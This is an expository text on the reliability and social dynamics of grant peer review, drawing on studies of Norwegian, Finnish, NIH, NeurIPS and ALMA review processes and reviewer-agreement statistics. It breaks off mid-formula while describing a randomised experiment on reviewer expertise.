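For *New Light on Old Boys* (1991), G. D. L. Travis and Harry Collins observed grant committees of the Science and Engineering Research Council, then Britain's main public funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Critics of peer review suspected committee members of favoring their friends. Travis and Collins thought this the less interesting problem because it would have little effect on the overall direction of science. If a committee funded a friend's laboratory over an equally capable stranger's, the same experiment would still be done, though the stranger would have a grievance.

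They considered cognitive particularism more important. This means favouring a proposal because it belongs to one's own school of thought. A reviewer committed to one explanation of a phenomenon may support proposals to develop it and oppose proposals to pursue a rival. If most of the committee shares the commitment, the rival gets no money and nobody learns whether it was right. Reviewers can do this in good faith, since they believe a project built on a theory they think mistaken would waste money.

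The usual safeguards against favouritism do little to stop panel members from favouring applicants who share their views. Conflict-of-interest rules require members to leave the room when a colleague's application comes up, but not when the applicant merely agrees with them. Some funders recruit reviewers from abroad. Peterson and Husu (2025), in *Peer review across borders*, interviewed staff and panellists at a European funder that had replaced national panels with international ones, and found that reviewers' greater distance from applicants made the process more impartial. A foreign reviewer is less likely to be the applicant's friend, but can easily belong to the same school of thought.

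Travis and Collins found that British committees working from outside referees' written reports tried to correct for the referees' points of view, according to Liv Langfeldt's summary in a paper reprinted in *Peer review in an Era of Evaluation* (Forsberg, Geschwind and colleagues, 2022). To do that, a member has to know which camp a referee belongs to and how people in that camp write about the other one. This knowledge is the interpretive part of referred expertise, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar referee, and the member making the correction may belong to a camp too.

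It is also hard to say when a preference for one school of thought is a bias. Travis and Collins held that committees should judge applications on universal criteria such as scientific merit. Langfeldt contrasts this with the view that reviewers help to define good research, so disagreement within a panel may simply represent a healthy range of opinion. The physicists who ignored Weber's 1996 paper were also dismissing the line of work it belonged to, and Collins counted that as expertise. Committee members look much the same to an observer whether they are protecting their own school or declining to fund one that no longer has scientific promise.

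### Panels with more than one specialist

A second specialist, preferably from a different school, ought to help. In *Communicating and compromising on disciplinary expertise in the peer review* (2012), Katri Huutoniemi studied four panels at the Academy of Finland, the national research funder, which covered environmental ecology, environmental sciences, social sciences, and environment and society. She and Michèle Lamont had already compared them with the American fellowship panels Lamont had studied in *Comparing Customary Rules of Fairness* (2011).

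Members of panels drawn from a single discipline deferred to one another less. Several of them knew the same material, so nobody could win an argument just by being the expert. In panels that mixed specialists from different disciplines, deference worked much as it had in the fellowship competitions. Members of generalist panels, and of panels on subjects of wide interest such as environment and society, respected disciplinary territory less and appealed more openly to general arguments and intuition. Deference was strongest where each member knew something well that the others did not know at all, so ignorance alone does not fully explain it.

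When two experts disagreed, they had to negotiate. Huutoniemi describes two panellists who were both experts in case-study methods but came from different theoretical backgrounds and disagreed sharply on several proposals. In a passage quoted by Philipps (2024), in *Dealing with potentials and drawbacks of peer review panels*, they talked privately over breakfast and agreed on where their criteria could overlap. Huutoniemi says panellists settled disputes by learning from each other, by compromising, or by trusting each other's integrity and intuition. Learning is the most useful of these for judging a proposal's content, while trust is again a form of deference. It is hard to tell from the breakfast story alone how much each contributed to the agreement. The rest of the panel presumably had little choice but to accept it.

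Members can pick up some understanding of a field through informal conversation. Philipps also quotes a panellist from an earlier study by Peterson and Husu as saying that talking during breaks gives people who are not really into an area a chance to understand what its specialists find difficult. Collins gained much more of this kind of understanding from years among physicists. What members learn during breaks may help them follow an argument, but it is hardly enough for them to start one.

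The comparison with the American panels did find differences between disciplines. Science panellists talked less about judging each proposal by its own field's standards, and cared more about applying the same criteria to every proposal and setting aside personal taste. Lamont and Huutoniemi compared the social science and humanities panels to a democratic deliberation, and the science panels to a court in which members present a case to a jury. But the panels also differed in whether members scored or ranked proposals, and in whether they advised the funder or made the decision. Strategic voting and horse-trading seemed rarer where members scored and advised, so the funder's procedures may explain some of the differences that appear to come from scientific culture.

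A grant committee can hear the arguments for and against an application only if it has two members who know the application well enough to make them. The Academy of Finland's *Responsibly organised application review creates base for high quality research funding* emphasizes comprehensive review by the whole panel and states that one expert's precise knowledge of an area is "not at the core of panel activities". Other funders have left much more to individual reviewers.

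### Who reads the proposals

Langfeldt's study, *The Decision-Making Constraints and Processes of Grant Peer Review*, first published in 2001, covered the Research Council of Norway's 1997–98 funding round. She examined 619 applications in ten fields, observed panel meetings and interviewed 25 panel members. The council had recently been formed from five older ones, and its divisions still reviewed applications in very different ways.

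| Division | Panel | Who assessed each application | How the ranking was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and Health | 10 members | Every panel member | Average marks, discussion and the chair's discretion |
| Environment and Development | 9 members from many disciplines | One outside reviewer, then the panel member responsible | Discussion, negotiation or majority vote |
| Science and Technology | Advisory only, with no real influence | Usually two outside reviewers | Staff worked from the average marks |
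| Culture and Society | 3–5 members, mostly from one discipline | One panel member, seldom with an outside reviewer | Discussion, negotiation or majority vote |

The medical panels came closest to letting every member check every verdict. In one discussion, the average mark was 2.3 (1.0 was the best possible), and the chair asked a member why he had given 2.9. He replied that the applicant had little experience. The chair listed the applicant's earlier achievements and called the project fundable. Another member found the design imprecise, a third disagreed, and nobody changed a mark. Discussion altered the average for 34 per cent of applications in this panel, and for 48 per cent in a second medical panel, where the chair could adjust marks after hearing the arguments. Even when everyone had read the proposal, the effect of an argument depended partly on who could change the marks.

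Reading everything also has a drawback. The pre-clinical panel had 101 applications, and its members gave particular weight to applicants' past publications, although the guidelines listed the project first. This may be partly because a publication list is quicker to judge than a method. Speed can't be the whole reason, though, because the clinical panel had 86 applications and paid more attention to weaknesses in method and design.

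The environment panel had the opposite problem, because no single discipline could have supplied all its members. Council staff chose one outside reviewer for each application, on grounds unclear to the panel. The panel changed the reviewer's mark for 51 per cent of applications. Members may have been correcting for a reviewer's severity or school of thought, as the British committees did, or overruling someone who knew the subject better. When they ranked fellowship candidates, the five above the cut-off came from sociology, history, biology, geography and agriculture. Sharing out awards among disciplines spares a panel some of the comparisons it is least able to make.

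In Science and Technology, which included mathematics and biology, nobody with scientific standing compared the applications. The two outside reviewers gave the same mark in only 30 per cent of cases, so an applicant's chances could depend heavily on which reviewers the staff picked. One member of an advisory panel complained that everything now depended on one staff member being good at the job.

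Panels also improvised ways to choose between applications with identical marks. Langfeldt illustrates the consequences with a simplified case in which three members rank six applications, a to f, and there is money for three of them.

| Rank | Member X | Member Y | Member Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | f |
| 2 | b | d | b |
| 3 | c | e | e |
| 4 | d | a | d |
| 5 | e | f | c |
| 6 | f | c | a |

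If each member picks one winner, the panel funds a, b and f. If each member votes for three, b gets three votes, e gets two and the rest get one each. The panel funds b and e, and the last grant goes to a because X has had less success than the others. If the panel eliminates applications by majority vote, it can remove f, c and a, which leaves b, d and e. Only b is funded under all three methods, and d can beat a and f, the first choices of two members, even though it is nobody's favourite.

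These procedures affect how much harm cognitive particularism can do. When each member gets to pick a favourite, a proposal from a minority school needs only one supporter. Elimination by majority favours projects that no member strongly opposes. A tight budget can also discourage risk. One panel turned down an unorthodox project that one member doubted and another found charming, and the chair remarked that with a better budget they could have taken a chance on one wild card a year.

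In *Expert panels evaluating research*, Langfeldt (2004) examined six international evaluations of Norwegian research, in which panels assessed existing research, not proposals. Panel members had little overlapping expertise, divided up most of the work and interacted little. She concluded that this way of organising the work may have been decisive for the evaluations' conclusions. Most judgements in such a panel's joint report may each have come from a single member.

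### Reading for an audience

Kristin Oxley, an adviser at the Research Council of Norway, has since observed far more panels than earlier researchers did. *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025) draws on observations of 75 panels and interviews with 82 panellists, collected over three years from eight competitions at five national, Nordic and European funders. By March 2026, when she presented further results in Oxley, Schjølberg and Strøm's *Hvordan jobber fageksperter med vurdering av søknader*, the totals had reached 81 panels and 94 interviews. Because the panels cover social science and interdisciplinary work as well as natural science, they are better evidence about grant panels in general than about any one group of disciplines.

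In *Meetings that matter*, Oxley (2025) argues that part of a panel's value comes before it meets. She uses a distinction from psychology between systematic processing, which is effortful and analytic, and heuristic processing, which relies on shortcuts. Panellists who expect to explain their marks to colleagues worry about their reputations, and this can make them read more systematically. One told her of waking at four in the morning before a meeting and rechecking all the grades and notes. Another had just received an automatic email about an application to a different funder and could not remember reviewing it, but expected to remember the Norwegian proposals because of having to discuss them in front of colleagues. That panellist was speaking to an employee of the Norwegian council and may have been a little polite. Still, it is plausible that expecting a discussion makes panellists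 read more carefully, whether or not a proposal is in their specialty.

Panellists can correct mistakes during the meeting. One said that the reasoning behind their score of four had been "just wrong" and offered to raise it to six out of seven. An observer can record that change and the reason given for it, which is better evidence than Lamont could usually get from panellists' recollections. But the observer can't tell whether the panellist understood the correction or took a colleague's word for it.

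Another panellist in the same open competition read less carefully, and admitted to going much faster through proposals for which someone else was first or second reviewer. For those, the panellist considered whether the idea was likeable and understandable and whether the proposal was "put together in a proper way", which means relying on taste and on presentation as a proxy for quality. At a meeting of NordForsk, the Nordic research funder, a member who wanted to speed up offered to lower a score from six to four because the proposal had been so hard to understand. The others agreed, the overall score also fell, and the member remarked on how fast that had been. The proposal may have been badly written or just too difficult for its readers.

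Almost every reviewer of an interdisciplinary proposal is an outsider to some part of it. Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, finds that individual reviewers tend towards cognitive particularism and that panel discussion can reinforce it. Reviewers mostly assess the part of the project they know. One who understood only half of a proposal was reluctant to give it the top mark and gave it a middling one. Lamont's panellists said they were generous when they could not judge, but this reviewer was cautious, and in a tight competition a middling score usually means rejection. Another of Oxley's panellists said that colleagues would often tell the panel to disregard their marks on topics outside their area, but that the easiest thing was still to average the whole list, which meant counting those marks anyway.

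Discussion helped some interdisciplinary proposals and hurt others. A social science panel had scored one COVID project between four and six. One member had given it fours because there was plenty of money for COVID research elsewhere. Another, who had given it sixes, now decided that it was really a science project in a "social science wrapper" and that the scores should reflect this. On a NordForsk panel, two members defended a project that outside reviewers had criticised severely, arguing that those reviewers were judging it from within single disciplines and missing what it gained by combining them. A sceptical colleague had suggested a five, and they settled on a little over six. This resembles the correction that Travis and Collins described and carries the same risk, since the overruled reviewers may have been right about the science.

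Oxley also finds that panellists pay more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and that discussion tends to strengthen this habit. Scoring instructions that equate a top mark with a faultless proposal make it worse, as do low success rates, which lead panellists to see their job as rejecting applications. Having to discuss proposals with colleagues could lead a panellist who is afraid of looking foolish to read more carefully but choose worse. Such a panellist has good reason to look for faults, because a colleague may point out a missed fault in the meeting, while nobody will mention a discovery that the panel failed to fund.

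Oxley therefore claims only that panel review can lead to different outcomes from adding up separate reviews. Langfeldt likewise did not set out to decide whether peer review was reliable or biased. Showing that one procedure chooses better would require a test such as having a second panel judge the same proposals, which Lamont's study also lacked. Kevin Boudreau, who surveys randomised experiments on peer review in a paper revised in January 2026, notes that causal research on it has been limited. Applicants occasionally make a crude version of the two-panel comparison themselves. Svenn-Erik Mamelund, who heads a pandemic research centre in Oslo, sent nearly the same proposal to the European Research Council and the Research Council of Norway, and the responses were wildly different, according to Times Higher Education's *Research grant assessments under scrutiny amid disparities* (2025).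 The two funders may have wanted different things, or one may have misjudged the science, and observing both panels would have shown how each reached its view without establishing which was right.

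## How far reviewers agree: the mock NIH panels

One way to test a panel is to give its applications to other panels and compare the results. NIH keeps its study sections confidential, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set up its own. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes four "constructed study sections" in which experienced NIH reviewers scored proposals from the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications.

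### Four panels, one pool of applications

A retired NIH official who had long run study sections chose the applications. NIH had funded 16 of them on first submission. The other nine were the original versions of applications that NIH had rejected at first and funded after revision. The team replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. The reviewers had all recently won grants from NIH's National Cancer Institute. There were 42 of them according to the 2017 paper, but 43 according to the team's 2018 follow-up. Three panels met in a hotel near Chicago's O'Hare airport, and a smaller one met by video.

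The panels followed NIH's usual procedure. An official assigned three members to each application by expertise and gave the leading role to the one whose background was most relevant. These three scored the application in advance from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Each panel then dropped the half of its applications with the worst average scores and discussed each of the others for about 15 minutes. The three assigned reviewers then announced their final scores, and the other members wrote theirs down privately. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 78 per cent rated the meeting as very similar or identical to a real one, though they knew that no money depended on it.

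Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance, and negative when they agree less than that. By convention, 0.80 counts as reliable and 0.67 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.08 for the individual scores before the meetings. After discussion, it averaged 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so one panel's score for an application did not help predict another's.

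The table shows three of the applications, labeled with their applicants' invented names. Foster and Henry are the only two that all four panels discussed. The "before" figures are averages for the three assigned reviewers, and the "after" figures are averages for the whole panel.

| Application | Stage | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | Before | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
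| Abel | After | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | Not discussed |
| Foster | Before | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Foster | After | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Henry | Before | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Henry | After | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The panels had no measurable agreement about the better half of the applications before they met, and still had none after discussing them. For the discussed applications, alpha between the panels' average scores was −0.01 before the meetings, according to a footnote in the paper, and −0.05 afterwards. The higher pre-meeting alpha of 0.23 isn't comparable with the −0.05 because it covers all 25 applications, including those eliminated in the first cut.

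Discussion seemed to push the panels' scores further apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Within the panels, however, scores moved closer together. In each of the first two, the average gap among the three assigned reviewers shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7.

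### Score calibration talk

The team filmed the meetings and searched the transcripts for what it calls score calibration talk, in which reviewers justify a score or question someone else's. It found 71 instances, which took up about 31 minutes in total. In 56 of them, reviewers explained their own scores, for instance by saying that a four was mainly due to problems with the approach. In the other 15, they challenged a colleague's score, as in the remark quoted in the paper's title, "Your comments are meaner than your score".

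Some challenges changed scores within seconds. On the application by "Molloy", all three assigned reviewers in the first panel announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the discussion had raised serious concerns and that four was "a very high score". One reviewer changed to 5, a worse score, the other two followed, and the panel's final average was 5.0. Another panel gave the same application 3.0, and a third dropped it without discussion. The chair had added no facts about the science but had changed the panel's understanding of what score an application with those faults should get.

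NIH attaches a word such as "outstanding" or "excellent" to each score but lets reviewers decide what deserves it. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a presentation to the agency, compared this to how 41 degrees Fahrenheit counts as warm in Wisconsin and cold in Florida. Members of a panel settle on a shared meaning for the scores as they talk, but that meaning differs between panels, which don't hear each other's discussions.

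NIH's procedure also pushes a panel's scores together. Members who were not assigned an application are expected to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, or to say openly that they are going outside it. A later paper, *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019), describes the other members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. After discussion, alpha averaged 0.55 among the assigned reviewers alone and 0.67 when the team included everybody else. Much of the agreement inside a study section is therefore deference by people who may barely have read the application.

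Conformity can also explain why panels diverged from one another. When three reviewers judge independently, a harsh one and a generous one partly cancel out in the average. If two of them adopt the third's view, the average becomes one person's opinion, which varies more from panel to panel than an average of three. The data fit this account, since panels tended to diverge more on applications where their own reviewers had converged more (a correlation of −0.61). Pier and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between the number of challenges in a panel and the number of changed scores, but they acknowledge that this is very weak evidence because there were only four panels.

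Some of the disagreement in the mock panels may have come from how reviewers used the scale rather than how they judged the science. An investigator quoted in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, was surprised that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into scores, but that reviewers differed from one another in how they did it. Evidence from Norway suggests that correcting for each reviewer's habits would not remove most of the disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and found that adjusting for each reviewer's usual severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications, in ways that their general strictness did not predict.

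Discussion had a similar effect in real panels in Finland. In a 2012 study that Pier and colleagues summarise, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, which judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's health research council. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Discussion may also matter less to applicants than the shifts in the mock panels suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line.

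### What a reliability coefficient measures

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. The rest comes from the reviewers, their reactions to particular proposals, and chance. Suppose that a proposal's true score is the average it would get from an unlimited number of qualified reviewers. Write τ² for the variance of true scores across proposals and σ² for the variance of individual reviewers' scores around them. The reliability of a single review is then

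r = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers leaves τ² unchanged and divides σ² by k. Substituting this into the formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, a single review has a reliability of 0.2. Reliability rises to 0.43 with three reviewers and 0.71 with ten, so the first two extra reviewers add 0.23 and the next seven add only 0.28. It takes twelve reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and few funders can find that many qualified people for every application.

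The formula works well on the mock panels' scores from before the meetings. Starting from 0.08 for one reviewer, it predicts 0.22 for the average of three, close to the actual agreement of 0.23 between the panels' averages. It fails after discussion because it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, which they no longer are once reviewers have persuaded one another. For the same reason, the agreement of 0.67 within panels does not measure how reliable the panels' verdicts were.

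### Whether the applications were too alike

NIH had eventually funded every project in the pool, which makes low reliability more likely whatever the reviewers do. Statisticians call this range restriction. If removing the weak proposals in the example above lowered τ² from 1 to 0.1, the reliability of a single review would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, even if the reviewers were as careful as before.

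Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how large the effect can be. They analysed the scores that reviewers gave, before discussion, to 2,076 real NIH applications of every quality. The reliability of a single review was 0.34, and three reviewers together reached 0.61, which is good by one rule of thumb. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the estimated reliability fell to exactly zero once fewer than 69 per cent remained. The pattern was almost the same in data from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which reviews proposals on behalf of funders.

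They also found that the standard methods for estimating τ² return exactly zero whenever the proposals' average scores differ by less than the noise among reviewers would predict. With two or three reviewers per proposal, this can easily happen by chance when τ² is small but above zero. The Wisconsin team's 2018 paper had reported a reliability of zero, with a confidence interval reaching up to 0.14, and concluded that there was no agreement among reviewers. Other writers then cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary, but the NIH data across the full range contradict that claim.

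Range restriction probably does not explain all of the Wisconsin result, however. Erosheva and colleagues selected their top applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which narrows the spread of average scores more than selection by a separate judgment would. The Wisconsin study instead selected applications by NIH's earlier decisions, and NIH had at first turned down nine of the 25.

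A funder with money for one application in ten has to choose among good ones, so agreement about weak applications is of little help to the funder or to strong applicants. Erosheva and colleagues accept that agreement about the best applications is important. But in a shorter paper, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, they reply that NIH tells reviewers to score against the whole range of possible applications, so the scores cannot show how well the same reviewers would do if asked to compare only the best. They suggest separating the two tasks, but an experiment would have to show that reviewers agree more when comparing only the best.

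A larger dataset from Wisconsin addresses the small number of reviewers but not the restricted range. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications from 12 areas of biomedical science, with about 26 reviewers for each application. NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and the rest after revision, and the reviewers again saw the original versions. Three reviewers together had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer, the same as in the mock panels.

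Bad luck with a few reviewers therefore probably doesn't explain the 0.08. Much of the gap between it and the 0.34 in NIH's own data must come from the weak applications that neither Wisconsin pool contained. The gap may also arise because NIH's reviewers knew who the applicants were, while the Wisconsin reviewers saw invented names. Shared respect for a famous laboratory would raise agreement in the real data without making anyone a better judge of the science.

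### Whether reviewers ought to agree

Carole Lee, a philosopher at the University of Washington and one of Erosheva's co-authors, questions whether high agreement is desirable, arguing that low reliability can accompany better decisions. Editors and programme officers often choose reviewers because they know different things. A statistician may object to an application's sample size while a tumour biologist admires its hypothesis. Their scores differ, but both may be right, and the funder learns more than it would have from two biologists who agreed.

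Lee acknowledges a drawback, that the outcome can depend on whose perspective happens to be represented. In a blog post, Steven Hill concludes from the argument that if reviewers' differences are legitimate, they should discuss them first, because turning them into numbers and averaging early throws away what the reviewers know.

The mock panels allow a partial test of whether reviewers disagree mainly because each sees a different part of the truth. The official had spread expertise evenly across the four meetings, so the panels should have reached similar verdicts once their members had pooled their knowledge, but they did not. Disagreement among the 412 scientists is also hard to explain this way, because all of them acted as lead reviewers with expertise matched to the application, and nobody had asked them to cover different aspects of it. Their agreement was also low when they judged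 one aspect at a time, with the possible exception of the investigator. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on an application's significance would take between 17 and 21 reviewers.

Complementary expertise can therefore explain only part of the disagreement in these studies. Lee's point still shows that two reviewers can give different scores and both know what they are talking about, though people often infer otherwise.

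### Other funders, journals and conferences

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon ran the classic experiment in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half funded and half rejected, and sent them to new reviewers. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that winning a grant depends to a significant extent on which reviewers an applicant happens to get.

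The table compares reliability figures from that experiment with others, all for scores given before discussion. Most come from Erosheva and colleagues' survey of earlier studies. The Norwegian figures are from Hesselberg and colleagues, and the single-reviewer figure for the 412 scientists is the one calculated above.

| Funder | Applications | One reviewer | Average of all reviewers (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
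| US National Science Foundation, 1981 experiment | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331, weakest 22% excluded | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 (about 3) |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3 to 5) |
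| NIH, mock panels | 25, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.22 (3) |
| NIH, 412 scientists | 48, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.2 (3) |

The Wisconsin results are the lowest here, so quoting 0.08 as the reliability of grant review in general is misleading. A fairer summary is that differences between proposals account for between a sixth and a third of the variation in individual reviewers' scores, and that combining scores from the handful of reviewers funders normally use raises this to about half.

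Natural scientists do not clearly agree more than other scholars. In the 1981 data, reliability was lowest in chemical dynamics (0.18) and highest in economics (0.37). The Austrian fund found reviewers more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the difference was small. They also measured disagreement differently, by how many points each score differed from the application's average.

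The choice of measure also explains an apparent exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research fellowships and training networks. They too measured distance from the average, and most proposals scored high. Reviewers who give nearly everything a high mark will give similar scores without telling the proposals apart. Among the four Norwegian funders, for example, the Foundation Dam's reviewers differed by the fewest points but had the lowest reliability.

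Journal referees agree with each other about as much as grant reviewers do. A 2011 meta-analysis of 48 studies by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, cited in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), found a mean reliability of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. Kappa measures agreement on categories, such as accept or reject, beyond chance. If two referees each recommend accepting half of all papers, they will agree on half by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on about 58 per cent.

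The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how far whole committees agree. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review 166 of the submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Since they accepted fewer than a quarter of papers, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23 per cent, and the organisers estimated that roughly half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Consistency had hardly changed, even though the conference had grown enormously and had to recruit many less experienced reviewers.

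### Whether specialists agree with one another more

Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 per cent more disagreement among outside experts, whom funders had picked for their knowledge of an application's subject, than among panel members, who more often score work outside their own field. In a plan published before they analysed their data, they had predicted that the experts would agree more. Specialists should agree more if knowing a field lets a reviewer see how good a proposal is.

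The 15 per cent is the difference associated with expertise alone, because thoroughness was measured separately. Outside experts also count as thorough reviewers, which was associated with 6 per cent less disagreement. Adding the two effects, experts disagreed about 10 per cent more than ordinary panel members, or roughly a twentieth of a point on a seven-point scale. Funders may also have sent the hardest applications to outside experts, so the result is weak evidence that expertise causes disagreement. It is decent evidence, though, that expertise doesn't produce much agreement.

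Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, compared pairs of reviewers with more and less expertise. Expertise made no difference to how often a pair agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund. Both kinds of pair agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of poor applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best ones. The more expert pairs gave scores that were slightly further apart.

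Observatories offer a much larger test, because they have started asking applicants for telescope time to review one another. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) has used this system for smaller programmes, and in its trial asked reviewers how well they knew each proposal's subject. ESO's traditional referees agreed little. In a 2018 study of about 15,000 ESO proposals, Ferdinando Patat found that when one referee placed a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel did so about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance.

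The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile, moved most of its proposals to this system in 2021. Each applicant's team must supply a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals, and the observatory rejects the team's own proposal if the reviews don't arrive. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed about 80,000 of these reviews and a similar number from the earlier panels.

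They found that two reviewers who had read the same two proposals put them in the same order 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the underlying judgments are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a reliability of about 0.2 for one reviewer, as in the worked example, and about 0.7 for the average of the ten reviews each proposal receives. Reviewers here only rank proposals, so their disagreement cannot come from interpreting a rating scale differently.

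About 26 per cent of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers, fewer than the 41 per cent expected if ten reviewers per proposal ranked completely at random. Applicants who see both ranks in their results may well still think the process is a lottery.

Each member of ALMA's old panels read about 100 proposals across a broad area such as galaxies, whereas the new system gives each reviewer ten proposals chosen to match their expertise. Before discussion, the panellists' agreement was the same as the new reviewers', at 56 to 57 per cent. Discussion raised it to between 63 and 71 per cent, but this is agreement within a panel, which the Wisconsin experiment gives good reason to distrust. Agreement also did not rise sharply when ALMA replaced its keyword matching in 2023 with a machine-learning system that infers expertise from astronomers' past proposals.

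Donovan Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, asked reviewers to rate their own expertise on each proposal. The ratings broadly confirmed the keyword matches, which covered 94 per cent of assignments, but some reviewers claimed less expertise on individual proposals than their keywords implied. The old and new systems also differ in that the panellists were more senior and the new reviewers don't see applicants' names. Seniority seems to matter little, since agreement ranged only from 55.7 to 56.9 per cent across all pairings of career stages, from students to the most senior astronomers. But a student can know a narrow subject better than a professor, so this does not compare experts with outsiders.

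All of these comparisons are among working scientists, and even the less expert reviewers work in fields close to what they judge. Among these reviewers, more expertise does not bring more agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may notice more of the issues on which informed people can reasonably differ. People who know less may also agree for poor reasons. Of the qualities they scored, the 412 scientists agreed most on the investigator, for which three reviewers reached a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently whether or not it identifies good science. Two outsiders who both rely on an applicant's publication list can agree more closely than two specialists who have each found a different problem with the method.

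## Randomised experiments on who reviews

Funders normally choose reviewers to suit each application, which makes it hard to learn how reviewers' expertise affects their scores. If specialists give lower scores, the reason may be that they understand the applications better, or that staff sent them weaker ones. Assigning reviewers at random rules out the second explanation, but few funders will do it, because it means knowingly sending applications to people who know less about them.

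### A competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with administrators at an American medical school to run a randomised experiment on who reviews proposals. It took place within a real competition for seed grants, which pay for the first results a researcher needs before applying to NIH. Applicants submitted 150 proposals on diseases of the hormone system. Each had a single author, and the average length was about six pages. The twelve best won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million in grants in a second round.

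The team invited 180 of the school's most published researchers to review, in three equal groups. Those in the first group had published on the disease area, those in the second had not but had co-authors who did, and those in the third had no link to it. The 142 who accepted each received 15 randomly chosen proposals, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs and about 14 reviewers for each proposal. Reviewers worked alone, did not know who the applicants were, and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research".

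To measure intellectual distance, a professional librarian labelled every proposal with Medical Subject Headings, the fixed vocabulary of 26,579 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. Each proposal then becomes a list p of ones and zeros, one for each term. Each reviewer becomes a list r of how many of their papers carry each term. The overlap between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

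cos θ = (p · r) / (|p| |r|).

Suppose there are only three terms: insulin, obesity and bone density. A proposal about insulin and obesity is (1, 1, 0). A reviewer with eight papers on insulin and six on obesity is (8, 6, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.99 and an angle of 8 degrees. A reviewer with three papers on obesity and four on bone density is (0, 3, 4), which gives a cosine of 0.42 and an angle of 65 degrees. Multiplying all of a reviewer's counts by ten leaves the angle unchanged, so reviewers don't count as closer just because they have published more. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all the pairs from nearest to farthest and used each pair's percentile as their measure of distance.

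They also had to deal with the fact that nobody knows how good a proposal really is. Their main model was

score = a + b + β × distance + error,

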